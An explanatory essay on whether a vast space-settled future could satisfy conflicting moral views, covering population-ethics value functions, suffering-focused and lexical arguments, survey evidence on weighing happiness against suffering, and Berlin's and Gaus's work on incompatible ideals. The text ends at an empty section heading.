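# Can a vast future be very good for some without being terrible for others? Judging and designing compromise utopias

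## What the question asks

A compromise utopia is a future that several conflicting moral views each rate as very good, or at least not as terrible. A moral view here is a set of standards for ranking possible futures. Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future ask what a civilisation spread over many galaxies would be worth. Some think it would be the best thing that could ever happen. Others expect it to multiply suffering, or would rather leave the cosmos as it is. Whether any single future could satisfy all these people is an open question.

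Suppose that sixty billion years from now, humanity's descendants live around most of the stars they could reach. Nearly all of them are healthy, free and glad to be alive. Most are digital minds, which run on computers and have experiences or interests of their own. (Such minds may be possible, but this has not been established.) About one life in a billion is mostly agony, because some owners abuse the digital minds they run and some hobbyists simulate entire ancient ecosystems, including their predators. To power all of this, the settlers have taken apart nearly every planet they found.

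Two people can agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it is a triumph or a disaster. One sees that more people than anyone on Earth could have pictured now enjoy their lives where there was only rock and unused starlight, and that misery has become extremely rare. The other sees that far more beings live in agony than humans ever lived on Earth, and that almost nothing of the natural cosmos survives. Even a perfect measurement of the happiness and suffering in a future would not settle how to weigh one against the other. Southan's *Summary* of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering* separates these two problems.

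### How large the stakes are

Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so nothing sent from Earth today can ever reach some galaxies, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle still settle, cannot be larger than this and could be much smaller. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as much matter. All of these figures depend on the standard model, which Ord does not regard as settled science.

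Physical limits leave plenty of time to negotiate a compromise. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, or about one part in 5 billion of those within reach. Ord points out that a year's delay would make up for this loss if it improved what the civilisation went on to do in each galaxy by the same fraction.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the matter in the Virgo Supercluster alone could support. This region of galaxies includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. At ten billion people per star, 10²³ biological humans could live there at any one time. Simulated lives would require far fewer resources. Bostrom estimated that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them per century, assuming that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷.

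Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, extended the estimate to the whole reachable universe by multiplying the number of lives a region could support per century by the number of centuries a civilisation there might last. For digital minds, Newberry assumed that 1% of the available starlight would power them, at about 20 watts each, roughly what a human brain uses. For comparison, about 10¹¹ people have lived so far.

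| Region settled | Biological lives, whole future | Digital lives, whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for about a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

These totals apply only if settlement on the given scale happens, and Newberry offers the digital ones as illustrations. But the exact exponents matter less than the fact that even a small fraction of so many lives is a huge number. If one life in a billion is terrible, then a future of 10⁴⁵ lives includes 10³⁶ terrible ones, about ten trillion trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. So the same future can hold astronomical amounts of both happiness and misery.

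Bostrom assumes that the lives in question would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally decent conditions. He seems right that it could, but it is much less clear that every being would get those conditions. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, considers a society in which humans own digital beings and may do what they like with them, as with any other software. Those beings could fare much worse than they need to while the humans get most of what they want.

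### Good for someone, or good by a standard

*Value Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that calling something "good for" a person is usually a claim about that person's welfare. Philosophers distinguish this from the claim that something is simply good, or "good simpliciter". They disagree about whether things that have value for their own sake have it because they benefit someone, or independently of that, or whether both kinds of value exist. Abma's *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* surveys the arguments. Whichever position is right, the question about vast futures has two readings. It can be about whether a future is good or terrible for the beings who live in it, or about whether it is good or terrible by the standards of a moral view. Someone who holds such a view may apply it to galaxies they will never see.

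A future can be terrible in someone's view without being terrible for anyone living in it. Imagine that settlers reach a distant, lifeless galaxy, dismantle every planet, and build homes for a trillion people, all of whom have excellent lives. This is terrible for nobody in that galaxy. Yet someone who believes that untouched worlds have value of their own will see it as the destruction of a galaxy, however good the residents' lives are.

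A world can also be good according to someone's moral view but terrible for many of the people in it. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp describes a choice called Something or Nothing, which is whether to prevent a world that would contain many billions of excellent lives and many billions of lives of excruciating suffering, much worse than nothing for those who live them. Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas is a famous similar case with a single victim. Crisp's world is terrible for billions of its inhabitants, whatever theory of value one holds. But a person who adds up wellbeing could still rate it as good overall if the happiness exceeded the misery. A judge who consulted only that person's moral view could therefore approve a world with billions of victims. If the judge instead consulted only the inhabitants, they could approve the dismantled galaxy without noticing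 that anyone had reason to object.

### Compared with what

Whether a future counts as bad depends partly on the baseline. Crisp asks whether it would be bad overall if an asteroid destroyed all sentient life on Earth and prevented it from ever evolving again. This question compares the future with an empty world, whereas most political argument compares it with today's world. Forethought uses a scale on which human extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means about as good as the luckiest one in ten thousand outcomes.

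A society could fill the Milky Way with flourishing lives and leave every other galaxy alone. This would be a wonderful result compared with an empty universe or today's world. But for someone who thinks that twice the resources, used well, are twice as good, it would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, by Forethought's estimate. The rest is a shortfall, which is the difference in value between a future and the best achievable one. A harm is whatever makes a future worse than a stated baseline, such as an empty universe. In this person's view, the Milky Way society has an enormous shortfall even if nobody in it ever feels pain.

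People use the same alarming words for both. Bostrom's "waste" is a shortfall. So are most of the "moral catastrophes" in today's world that Forethought lists from the standpoint of various creeds, such as the decline of faith for many religious believers and the loss of species for environmentalists. These people think the world has lost a large part of what it could have been, but, as Forethought makes explicit, they need not think a world like today's would be worse than extinction. Someone who believes that the agony in the sixty-billion-year future outweighs everything else there does think that future is worse than nothing, and that another billion happy galaxies would not make up for it. A party to a compromise might well accept a shortfall to reach an agreement, but it is hard to see why anyone would volunteer for a future they consider worse than none at all.

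Judging a future by comparing it with today's world can mislead. Forethought suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Someone who goes further and thinks the present world is already worse than an empty one could agree that a proposed future improves on the present and still count it as a harm.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as harm to an individual being. On comparative accounts, harm is being worse off than before or than one would otherwise have been, while on non-comparative accounts it is being badly off (Unruh 2022, *A Hybrid Account of Harm*). Comparative accounts are hard to apply to a digital mind created in agony, because it had no earlier, better condition and would not exist without its creator's decision. It is simpler to ask whether that mind is badly off, and this looks like the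 safer test for beings that exist because of the plan being judged.

The choice of baseline also determines what counts as a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off (and the source of Eric Drexler's word "Paretotopia"). Settling a lifeless galaxy may be a Pareto improvement on today's world for everyone now alive who cares only about their own life. It is not one if the parties include someone who wants that galaxy to stay as it is. Minds that will suffer there also have grounds to object, although the usual list of parties omits them.

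*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many outcomes are possible between a nearly perfect future and a nearly worthless one, in part because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves and put them to different uses. If that is right, people with different views have something to bargain over. The question would matter less if those two extremes were the only possibilities.

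### Four views

Four moral views come up repeatedly in arguments about such futures, though few people hold any of them in a pure form.

A total utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it occurs and whoever has it. To this person, an unsettled galaxy is a lost opportunity on the scale shown in Newberry's table. Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed, very pleasant future confined to the Solar System and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A total utilitarian who values a future in proportion to its resources would take the gamble.

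Someone with a human-centred view is content with one flourishing galaxy or less. Forethought's "common-sense utopia" would suit this person well. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, happy and free to live almost as they please on Earth or beyond it, war has ended, and nature on Earth has been restored. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the matching intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giup a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Such a person has little use for distant galaxies but cares about what happens close to home and who governs. If digital minds had full voting rights and came to outnumber humans, someone who thinks that human values have a special importance might feel that almost everything worthwhile had gone.

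Suffering-focused views give special weight to preventing suffering, but they differ widely in how much. A mild version gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. A strong version, which Mogensen calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, holds that some lives contain so much suffering that no number of happy lives can make up for one of them. Mogensen finds this counterintuitive, mainly because it seems to favour human extinction, but shows that it follows from five premises that each look plausible. Crisp argues that it is as reasonable to deny as to assert that some amount of happiness could counterbalance a single hour of severe torture by electric shock. People with suffering-focused views can still accept some settlement of space. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks that colonising space would more likely increase total suffering than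 reduce it, but recommends letting others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards.

The preservationist wants most of the cosmos to remain untouched. Forethought says that some environmentalists and some people concerned with suffering want an "eternal nature preserve" covering most of the accessible universe. The two groups would agree about lifeless galaxies, but they might disagree about a galaxy with life, where preservationists would see wilderness to protect and those concerned with suffering would see animals in pain.

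The total utilitarian would probably call the sixty-billion-year future a triumph, perhaps with regret about the one life in a billion. The human-centred person may not mind it much if the settlers spared Earth and its surroundings. The preservationist would see it as a catastrophe, and on the stronger suffering-focused views it is worse than an empty universe. Tomasik (2017) suggests the modest goal of a civilisation that most competing camps would at least regard as "not atrocious". Tomasik expects some people would still object, such as those who give substantial moral weight to the simple suffering processes that an advanced civilisation's computers might run in enormous numbers.

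Judging a proposed future requires scoring it against a stated baseline under several moral views, checking whether those views' ideals can coexist, and estimating how much suffering the future would contain. Designing a better one also requires choosing a form of compromise, setting its terms, protecting the beings who have no say in it, and finding a way to make the compromise last.

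## Scoring one future by several moral views

To compare how different people would judge the same future, one can write each person's moral view as a function that takes what the future contains and returns a number for how good it is. Forethought defines these numbers using gambles. If someone is indifferent between a guarantee of some future and a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, that future has half the value of the best one for them. The method works for anyone whose preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as being able to rank any two prospects and never ranking them in a circle.

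The gambles leave open where zero lies and how large a unit is. Here, an empty universe scores zero, so a negative score means that a future is harmful, while a low positive score means only that it falls short of better ones. The size of a unit is still arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature, so a score of 5 on one view has no fixed relation to a score of 5 on another.

### Shares and counts

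Imagine a future with N lives. A share f of them consist of extreme suffering, and the rest are happy. Count each happy life as +1 and each terrible life as −k, so that k is the number of happy lives it takes to make up for one terrible one. The happy lives add N(1 − f), the terrible ones subtract kfN, and the value of the future is

V = N[(1 − f) − kf].

This is a linear view, since a future twice as large with the same mix of lives is twice as good (or twice as bad). The value is zero when f = 1/(1 + k). The future therefore breaks even when half its lives are terrible if k = 1, a quarter if k = 3, about 1% if k = 100, and about 0.1% if k = 1,000. Because N doesn't appear in this formula, the size of a future on a linear view affects how good or bad it is, but not whether it is good or bad.

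The weight k combines two problems that Southan separates, measuring suffering and weighing it morally. A total utilitarian who thinks agony is a thousand times as intense as everyday happiness will use k = 1,000 without giving suffering any special moral weight. Someone else might think the two are equally intense but use the same k because they give suffering a thousand times as much moral weight.

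Now let N be 10³⁰, Newberry's figure for a Solar System full of digital minds, and let one life in a billion be terrible. At k = 1,000, the future keeps 99.9999% of the value it would have if everyone were happy, and terrible lives could become almost a million times as common before the total fell to zero. A person with this view would call the future superb, even though it contains 10²¹ terrible lives, or ten billion for every human who has ever lived.

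No finite k can represent a lexical view, which is the strong kind of suffering-focused view. The simplest version compares two futures first by how many terrible lives they contain, and considers everything else only to break a tie. An empty universe contains none, so it beats the future with 10²¹ terrible lives. A person with a linear view would need a k of about a billion to rate this future as worse than nothing. The two judges agree on every fact and both reason correctly, but they disagree because the linear one looks at the share of terrible lives, f, and the lexical one looks at their number, fN.

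Limiting the number of terrible lives to 10¹¹, about one for each human who has ever lived, would require f to be 10⁻¹⁹, or one life in ten billion billion. Even that would not satisfy someone who holds a strict lexical view, though they would much prefer it to 10²¹ terrible lives.

### Views with a ceiling

A bounded view puts a ceiling on value, so someone who holds it can turn down a long-shot gamble on a near-best future that a total utilitarian would take. A simple example is v(x) = x/(x + c), where x is the amount of good, the ceiling is 1, and c is the amount of good that scores 0.5. If c is 10¹¹ happy lives, then 10¹² of them score 0.91 and 10³⁰ score almost exactly 1, so filling further galaxies with happy lives would add little value.

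If a view's ceiling on value applies to the whole universe, including whatever alien civilisations exist beyond the part we can observe, then humanity's contribution is probably a tiny step along a very long curve. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny step, so, as Forethought points out, such a view behaves like a linear one in practice. The ceiling matters here only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it.

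One can also apply the bounded function either before or after combining goods and bads. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the function to the result, v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and the bads separately and then adds the two scores, v(g) + v(−b). Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. If c is 1 and bads mirror goods, joint aggregation ranks the first future higher, at 0.90 to 0.83. Separate aggregation ranks the second higher, because the first scores only 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.83.

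The single bad unit lowers the score so much because it falls on the steep start of the curve for bads, while the last few goods fall where the curve for goods is almost flat. Once goods are near their ceiling, adding more gains almost nothing, and the score depends mainly on the remaining bads. Forethought imagines a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that puts one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to bad use. If one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then the same amount of bad gets halfway to the floor, and the whole civilisation scores no more than half of what it could have.

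The table shows scores for the future of 10³⁰ lives, calculated in the same way, with c set to 10¹¹ lives for illustration. On each scale, the same future with no terrible lives would score 1.

| View | One life in 10⁹ is terrible (10²¹ lives) | One life in 10¹⁹ is terrible (10¹¹ lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, k = 1,000 | 0.999999 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Bounded, joint, k = 1 | Almost exactly 1 | Almost exactly 1 |
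| Bounded, separate, k = 1, floor at −1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.5 |
| Bounded above only, separate, k = 1 | About −10,000,000,000 | About 0 |
| Lexical | Worse than an empty universe | Worse than an empty universe |

The person in the third row is far harder to please than the person in the first, even though the first gives a terrible life a thousand times the weight of a happy one and the third gives it no extra weight. So k is a poor guide to how much suffering someone will tolerate in a very large future.

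Joint aggregation has an odd consequence, though it looks like the easiest view to satisfy. If happy galaxies exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, the score is zero. Adding one small utopia around a single star then raises the total from as bad as extinction to mostly great. Forethought finds this implausible, and also rejects any meaningful floor on how bad things can get. Near a floor, more misery barely lowers the score, so someone who aggregates separately could approve a vast amount of extra suffering in return for a little happiness. Forethought's least implausible bounded view is therefore the one in the fourth row, with separate aggregation and no floor. Someone drawn to a bounded view because it does not require a huge future may still need one with almost nothing bad in it.

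### Putting the scores side by side

An average of the scores depends on how one converts between the views' units, and that choice is arbitrary. Forethought compares a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, to an ambitious one with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every view, the average strongly favours the cautious plan and puts the ambitious one far below extinction. This is mainly because one of the three views in the example has no lower limit, and the worst feasible future scores −10,000 on it. Forethought also tries matching the views' scales in pairs, using cases where the two views seem to agree, and then the ambitious plan scores much higher than the cautious one. Someone designing a compromise can avoid the problem by keeping the scores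 separate and asking whether each is high enough for the people who hold that view.

Separate columns also show when compromise is impossible. Two views are exactly opposed if one score always equals a constant minus a positive multiple of the other. Any change that pleases one person, including a change in the odds of a gamble, then displeases the other in proportion, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Someone who wants as much suffering as possible and someone who wants as little as possible are exactly opposed if neither cares about anything else.

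Most disagreements are milder. Suppose two people have linear views, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 1,000, and a project creates 500 happy lives for every terrible one. Per terrible life, the first person scores the project at +499 and the second at −500. If the project creates 2,000 happy lives for every terrible one, both approve. Both also approve of preventing a terrible life without making anyone else worse off. They disagree only about trades of between 1 and 1,000 happy lives per terrible one.

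People who rank every definite outcome in opposite orders may still gain from an agreement. Suppose a total utilitarian wants to settle as many galaxies as possible, and a preservationist wants to settle as few as possible but is almost fully satisfied once half of them are safe. If they toss a coin for the whole universe, each can expect about half of what they want. If they agree to settle 51% of it, the total utilitarian does slightly better than with the coin toss, and the preservationist does much better. Their views are not exactly opposed, because the total utilitarian values each additional galaxy equally, while the preservationist gains little from protecting more than half.

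### Why suffering might count for more

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) gives the most rigorous argument for a lexical view, though Mogensen does not claim that anyone should accept its conclusion. Two of its five premises are intuitions. One is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are not quite worth living. The other is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives. The remaining three premises are structural: that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better.

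Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad ones, say a thousand. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first intuition. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second intuition, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any group of good lives, so a single tortured life must also outweigh any group of good lives.

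Anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up one of these steps. Someone with a linear view gives up the first intuition. If a tortured life counts as −1,000,000 and a slightly bad one as −1, then two million slightly bad lives are worse than one tortured life. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. He thinks it plausible that some populations cannot be compared, but dropping the assumption that any two can be compared only weakens the conclusion. Some fixed number of tortured lives, rather than one, would then be needed to outweigh all the good.

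Some philosophers find direct support for a lexical view in the story of Omelas, the happy city that depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away because using the child this way is wrong, which is a separate matter from how good the city is overall. To test this, he imagines a case where the child is in a distant country and the city does not depend on the child's misery, but rescuing the child would destroy the city. In this case, he no longer has the intuition that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child in misery.

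Others argue that happiness and suffering differ in kind. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* discusses the argument that suffering always has a victim, whereas a happy life that nobody creates leaves no one worse off. Creating happiness in one place also does not undo suffering in another. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks a good theory should not favour trades that make well-off people even better off and someone else miserable, although many well-known results in population ethics assume that it must.

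A less radical argument is that perhaps each additional happy life adds a little less to the value of the world, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* traces versions of this idea to the philosophers Thomas Hurka and Derek Parfit. Parfit wrote that the badness of extra suffering never declines, but he eventually felt forced to reject the idea that the value of extra happiness declines. If the value of happiness has a ceiling, this kind of view fits the fourth row of the table.

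The usual objection to all of these arguments is that they make extinction look attractive. If missing happiness is never a loss, then an empty universe is at least as good as one with 10³⁰ happy people and a single victim. Mogensen defends the lexical view in two ways. Its supporters could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, and a ranking of populations does not by itself determine what anyone should do, since there may be other reasons to preserve humanity. The first defence gets weaker as the future gets larger. Even if the chance that any given life falls below the threshold is only one in 10²⁰, the expected number of such lives in a future of 10³⁰ is ten billion.

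Lexical views also have trouble with thresholds and risk. If the threshold is very high, someone would have to accept any amount of suffering just below it to prevent one case just above it. If the threshold is low, almost nothing except suffering matters. And if no benefit can justify even the slightest extra chance of extreme suffering, that chance should decide nearly every choice, even which road to take to the shops.

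Another reply is that we may underestimate how good happiness can be. Forethought cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. Forethought suspects both exaggerated, but adds that minds very different from ours might be capable of much better experiences than any human has had. They might also be capable of much worse ones, so this does not obviously favour either side.

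On the other hand, a purely linear view implies that, for any finite k, a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives that are barely worth living. Raising k only increases how many of these barely good lives are needed. People who find this unacceptable have a reason to move to a bounded or lexical view, whatever they think about Omelas.

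### What people say when asked

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on how non-philosophers weigh happiness against suffering. It reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans considered either a world of 1,000 people or a single life. The first group read that some of the people always felt as if they were falling in love and the others always felt as if they were being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was 76%, and the second group gave almost the same figure for the share of time a person would have to be happy.

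The break-even formula turns such answers into values of k. The table gives the averages for whole populations from this experiment and two others.

| Happiness compared with suffering | Share who must be happy | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
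| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering of equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

For the last row, Caviola and colleagues told participants that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, and excluded the few who did not accept this. The average answer was still above 50%, so people seem to give suffering some extra moral weight as well as imagining it to be more intense. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a total utilitarian would.

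Other questions produced different results. When Caviola and colleagues asked how much better or worse a world would be with one more very happy or very unhappy person, participants rated the happy addition about as good as the unhappy one was bad. This counts against the claim that most people see no value in creating happy lives. In a pilot study with 172 participants, which the Center for Reducing Suffering cites, the researchers asked what mix of happy and unhappy people would make participants willing to press a button that created a new world. On average, participants required about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. People may be stricter about creating a world than about judging an existing one.

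David Reinstein of the Unjournal, which commissions expert reviews of published research, collected two evaluations of this work. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording created part of the asymmetry. The researchers asked when a world would be "overall positive". If they had asked when it would be overall negative, participants might have demanded a clear majority of unhappy people. The other reviewer objected that an average of very different moral positions may not be a position anyone holds. They also noted that in one experiment, at most about a third of participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness.

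A future with one terrible life in a billion is far above break-even whether k is 1.6, 3 or 100, so these disputes about k hardly matter for it. It matters more whether people hold something like a linear view at all, and another of the experiments is more informative about that. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. So their concern about suffering kept growing with scale, but they stopped favouring additional happiness, roughly as in the fourth row of the table of views.

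The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, expects the pattern to continue at astronomical scales, but nobody in the experiment considered more than ten billion people. Some participants also worried about overcrowding, although they were told to assume there would be none. Lexical views may be common too. In a smaller survey of 99 people that the Center cites, about 45% said that no number of additional happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

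### A view that values variety

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a new kind of bounded view that he developed with Christian Tarsney. He objects to most existing theories because, if only the amount of wellbeing matters, the best use of a galaxy is to find the most efficient kind of happy mind and copy it as many times as possible. He thinks a future with a huge range of excellent lives would be better than endless copies of one, even if the copies were slightly happier.

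He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a map on which similar kinds lie close together. Each good experience sheds light on its own spot and a small area around it. The first few make the spot much brighter, but after many near-copies another one adds almost nothing. Bad experiences light up a second map in the same way, and the value of a world is the total light on the good map minus the total light on the bad one:

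V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds.

Here s is a spot on the map, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the amounts of happiness and suffering near it. The function φ rises towards a limit of 1, and C is the most value that the spot can contribute. In MacAskill's toy version, the map has nine squares and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Any number of copies of a single kind of happy life can score at most 6, because their happiness counts towards only some of the squares. A varied population can approach 9.

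How much easier a ceiling on value makes a person to satisfy depends on how many experiences it takes to get near that ceiling. MacAskill suggests that it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also considers the possibility that getting halfway to the limit for one kind takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. Together, these figures put the halfway point at roughly 10⁶⁰ experiences. A future of 10³⁰ lives with ten billion experiences each would contain only 10⁴⁰. At that size, value on this view grows almost in proportion to the number of experiences, so a person who held it would rate the future with one terrible life in a billion highly, but would still want nearly all the resources they could get.

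If the map fills up much sooner, a small share of the universe could come close to the ceiling, provided its inhabitants were varied enough. But the view adds up goods and bads separately, so the remaining suffering would then dominate, and the size of the loss would depend on how varied that suffering was. In the toy version, a world that scores 9 on the good map loses at most 6 points if it also contains unlimited copies of one kind of torment. If the torments are as varied as the joys, it can lose almost everything. Abused digital minds and simulated wild animals would probably suffer in many different ways.

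The twist creates the view's worst problem, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". Once a world contains enough of one kind of torment, adding more of it makes the world almost no worse, so a single mildly pleasant life could justify adding any amount. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a more extreme example. If other people had already filled the relevant parts of both maps, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat a sweet.

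MacAskill considers counting suffering linearly instead, but value would then have a ceiling and no floor, and a tiny chance of a vast amount of suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He also considers a floor much deeper than the ceiling. Some large and varied population of suffering lives would then be so bad that no population of good lives could outweigh it, which is a weak form of the lexical view. He regards his theory's implications for very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

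The Saturation View therefore does little to make people easier to satisfy about suffering, and it may not make them content with fewer galaxies. But it could make them happier with what others do with their galaxies, because anyone who wants the universe to contain many kinds of good life has a reason to welcome kinds they would never have chosen themselves.

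## Checking whether different ideals can be realised together

Scores measure how well a proposed future does on each moral view, but not whether some other future would do well on all of them. There may be no such future, however rich and skilled its builders are, because realising one ideal may interfere with realising another.

### Goods that exclude one another

The classic argument that some ideals cannot be realised together comes from *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, by the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1988). Berlin thought that many different things are good for their own sake and that some of them exclude others. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak at their mercy, and strict justice can rule out compassion. Whole ways of life conflict too, and Berlin credited Machiavelli with seeing that a society cannot fully combine the boldness of republican Rome with Christian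 humility. Berlin rejected the assumption, which he traced back to Plato, that every genuine question about how to live has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together, so that a perfect society would put them all into practice.

Philosophers call this position value pluralism. It differs from the view that values are matters of taste, because Berlin thought the goods on both sides of such a conflict were real. If he was right, a society that has every good in full is conceptually impossible, and better technology would not change that.

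How far this applies to a future of many galaxies depends on what causes each conflict. Liberty competes with welfare partly because somebody has to pay for the welfare, and the cost might be negligible for an extremely rich civilisation. But wealth would not remove the conflict between strict justice and mercy. First Things' *The One and the Many* notes that Berlin rarely limited his claim. He occasionally called a perfect society incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms", but usually wrote as if it would be incoherent in heaven too. He also thought the belief in such a society was dangerous, because people who expect to reach it may accept almost any sacrifice. He preferred an uneasy balance between values, with avoiding extreme suffering as the first priority.

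A common reply is that people can weigh conflicting values and find the right mix. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, finds versions of this view in the philosophers Stuart Hampshire, Henry Richardson and Charles Taylor, who draw on Aristotle's idea that virtue is a mean between extremes. If they are right, the perfect society has the best balance of values. Boot objects that courage lies between two bad things, cowardice and rashness, whereas liberty and equality are both good, so moving away from either loses something of value. Conflicting values also lack a common scale on which to find the midpoint. In a biblical example that Boot adapts, Abraham offers 300 pieces of silver for a burial plot and Ephron asks for 400. They can settle on 350 because both prices are in silver, but nobody can say how much adventure is worth the same as a given amount of contemplation.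 Boot concludes that many different balances are reasonable and that any choice among them is partly arbitrary.

This also casts some doubt on scoring, since someone who cannot rank two futures cannot give them numbers. But a compromise utopia does not have to be perfect or the only reasonable choice. The conflicts Berlin describes arise within a single life or a single society, so a civilisation with billions of worlds could be contemplative on some and adventurous on others.

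### No shared direction

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a different problem in his 2016 book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Even if several ideals are possible, people who hold different ones may disagree about which direction society should move in. Gaus (2018) illustrates part of the argument with a society that must organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each of these to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. The table shows four of them, with the justice scores a market socialist might give them.

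| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| One step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods makes things worse at first because, while markets still set incomes, the rich can sway the vote. Putting bureaucrats in charge of incomes would make the distribution fairer but give power to a class of experts and take society further from self-government. So the market socialist must choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a distant ideal that is much less certain, because nobody has seen a society like it. In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Holbo (2016) compares this choice to deciding whether to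 climb the mountain you are on or look for the highest one, which you probably can't see.

A second citizen, whose ideal is a market in everything, wants to hand public goods to the market, while the socialist wants to hand them to the voters. Neither step brings society closer to the other citizen's ideal. The two may also disagree about which changes are small, because on Gaus's account a perspective includes a judgement about which societies resemble each other. Diversity helps people notice possibilities that others have missed, but it also means that they are looking for different things. The same would happen in space, where a total utilitarian would see the first settlement in a lifeless galaxy as progress and a preservationist would see it as a loss.

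One reply is that people often don't have to choose, because some reforms improve society now and also bring it closer to the ideal. How often this happens depends on how strongly institutions affect each other. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which each of N parts interacts with K others. If K is zero, societies that differ in one respect have similar scores, and a series of improvements can lead to the best one. If every part interacts with every other, a society's score doesn't help predict the scores of societies that differ from it in one respect. In *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, David Wiens argues that Gaus's version inherits many of the limitations of the mountain metaphor. Gaus replies that its terms have exact mathematical definitions, as "player" does in game theory. This answers the charge of vagueness but doesn't show how strongly real institutions interact.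 As evidence of that, he cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing a single rule can lead to very different outcomes.

*Na cestě k ideálu* (Dufek and Mencl, 2021) contrasts Gaus, who would give up looking for a conclusive truth about ideal justice, with the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks that finding it is still one of philosophy's main goals. People who knew the ideal could judge how far short of it they fall, even if they never tried to reach it. But this would not settle which route to take for two people who still disagree about what the ideal is.

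Gaus's argument is strongest against plans that require everyone to pursue the same ideal. It is weaker against agreements about what to avoid, such as terrible lives that could be prevented without anyone losing anything.

### Where agreement runs out

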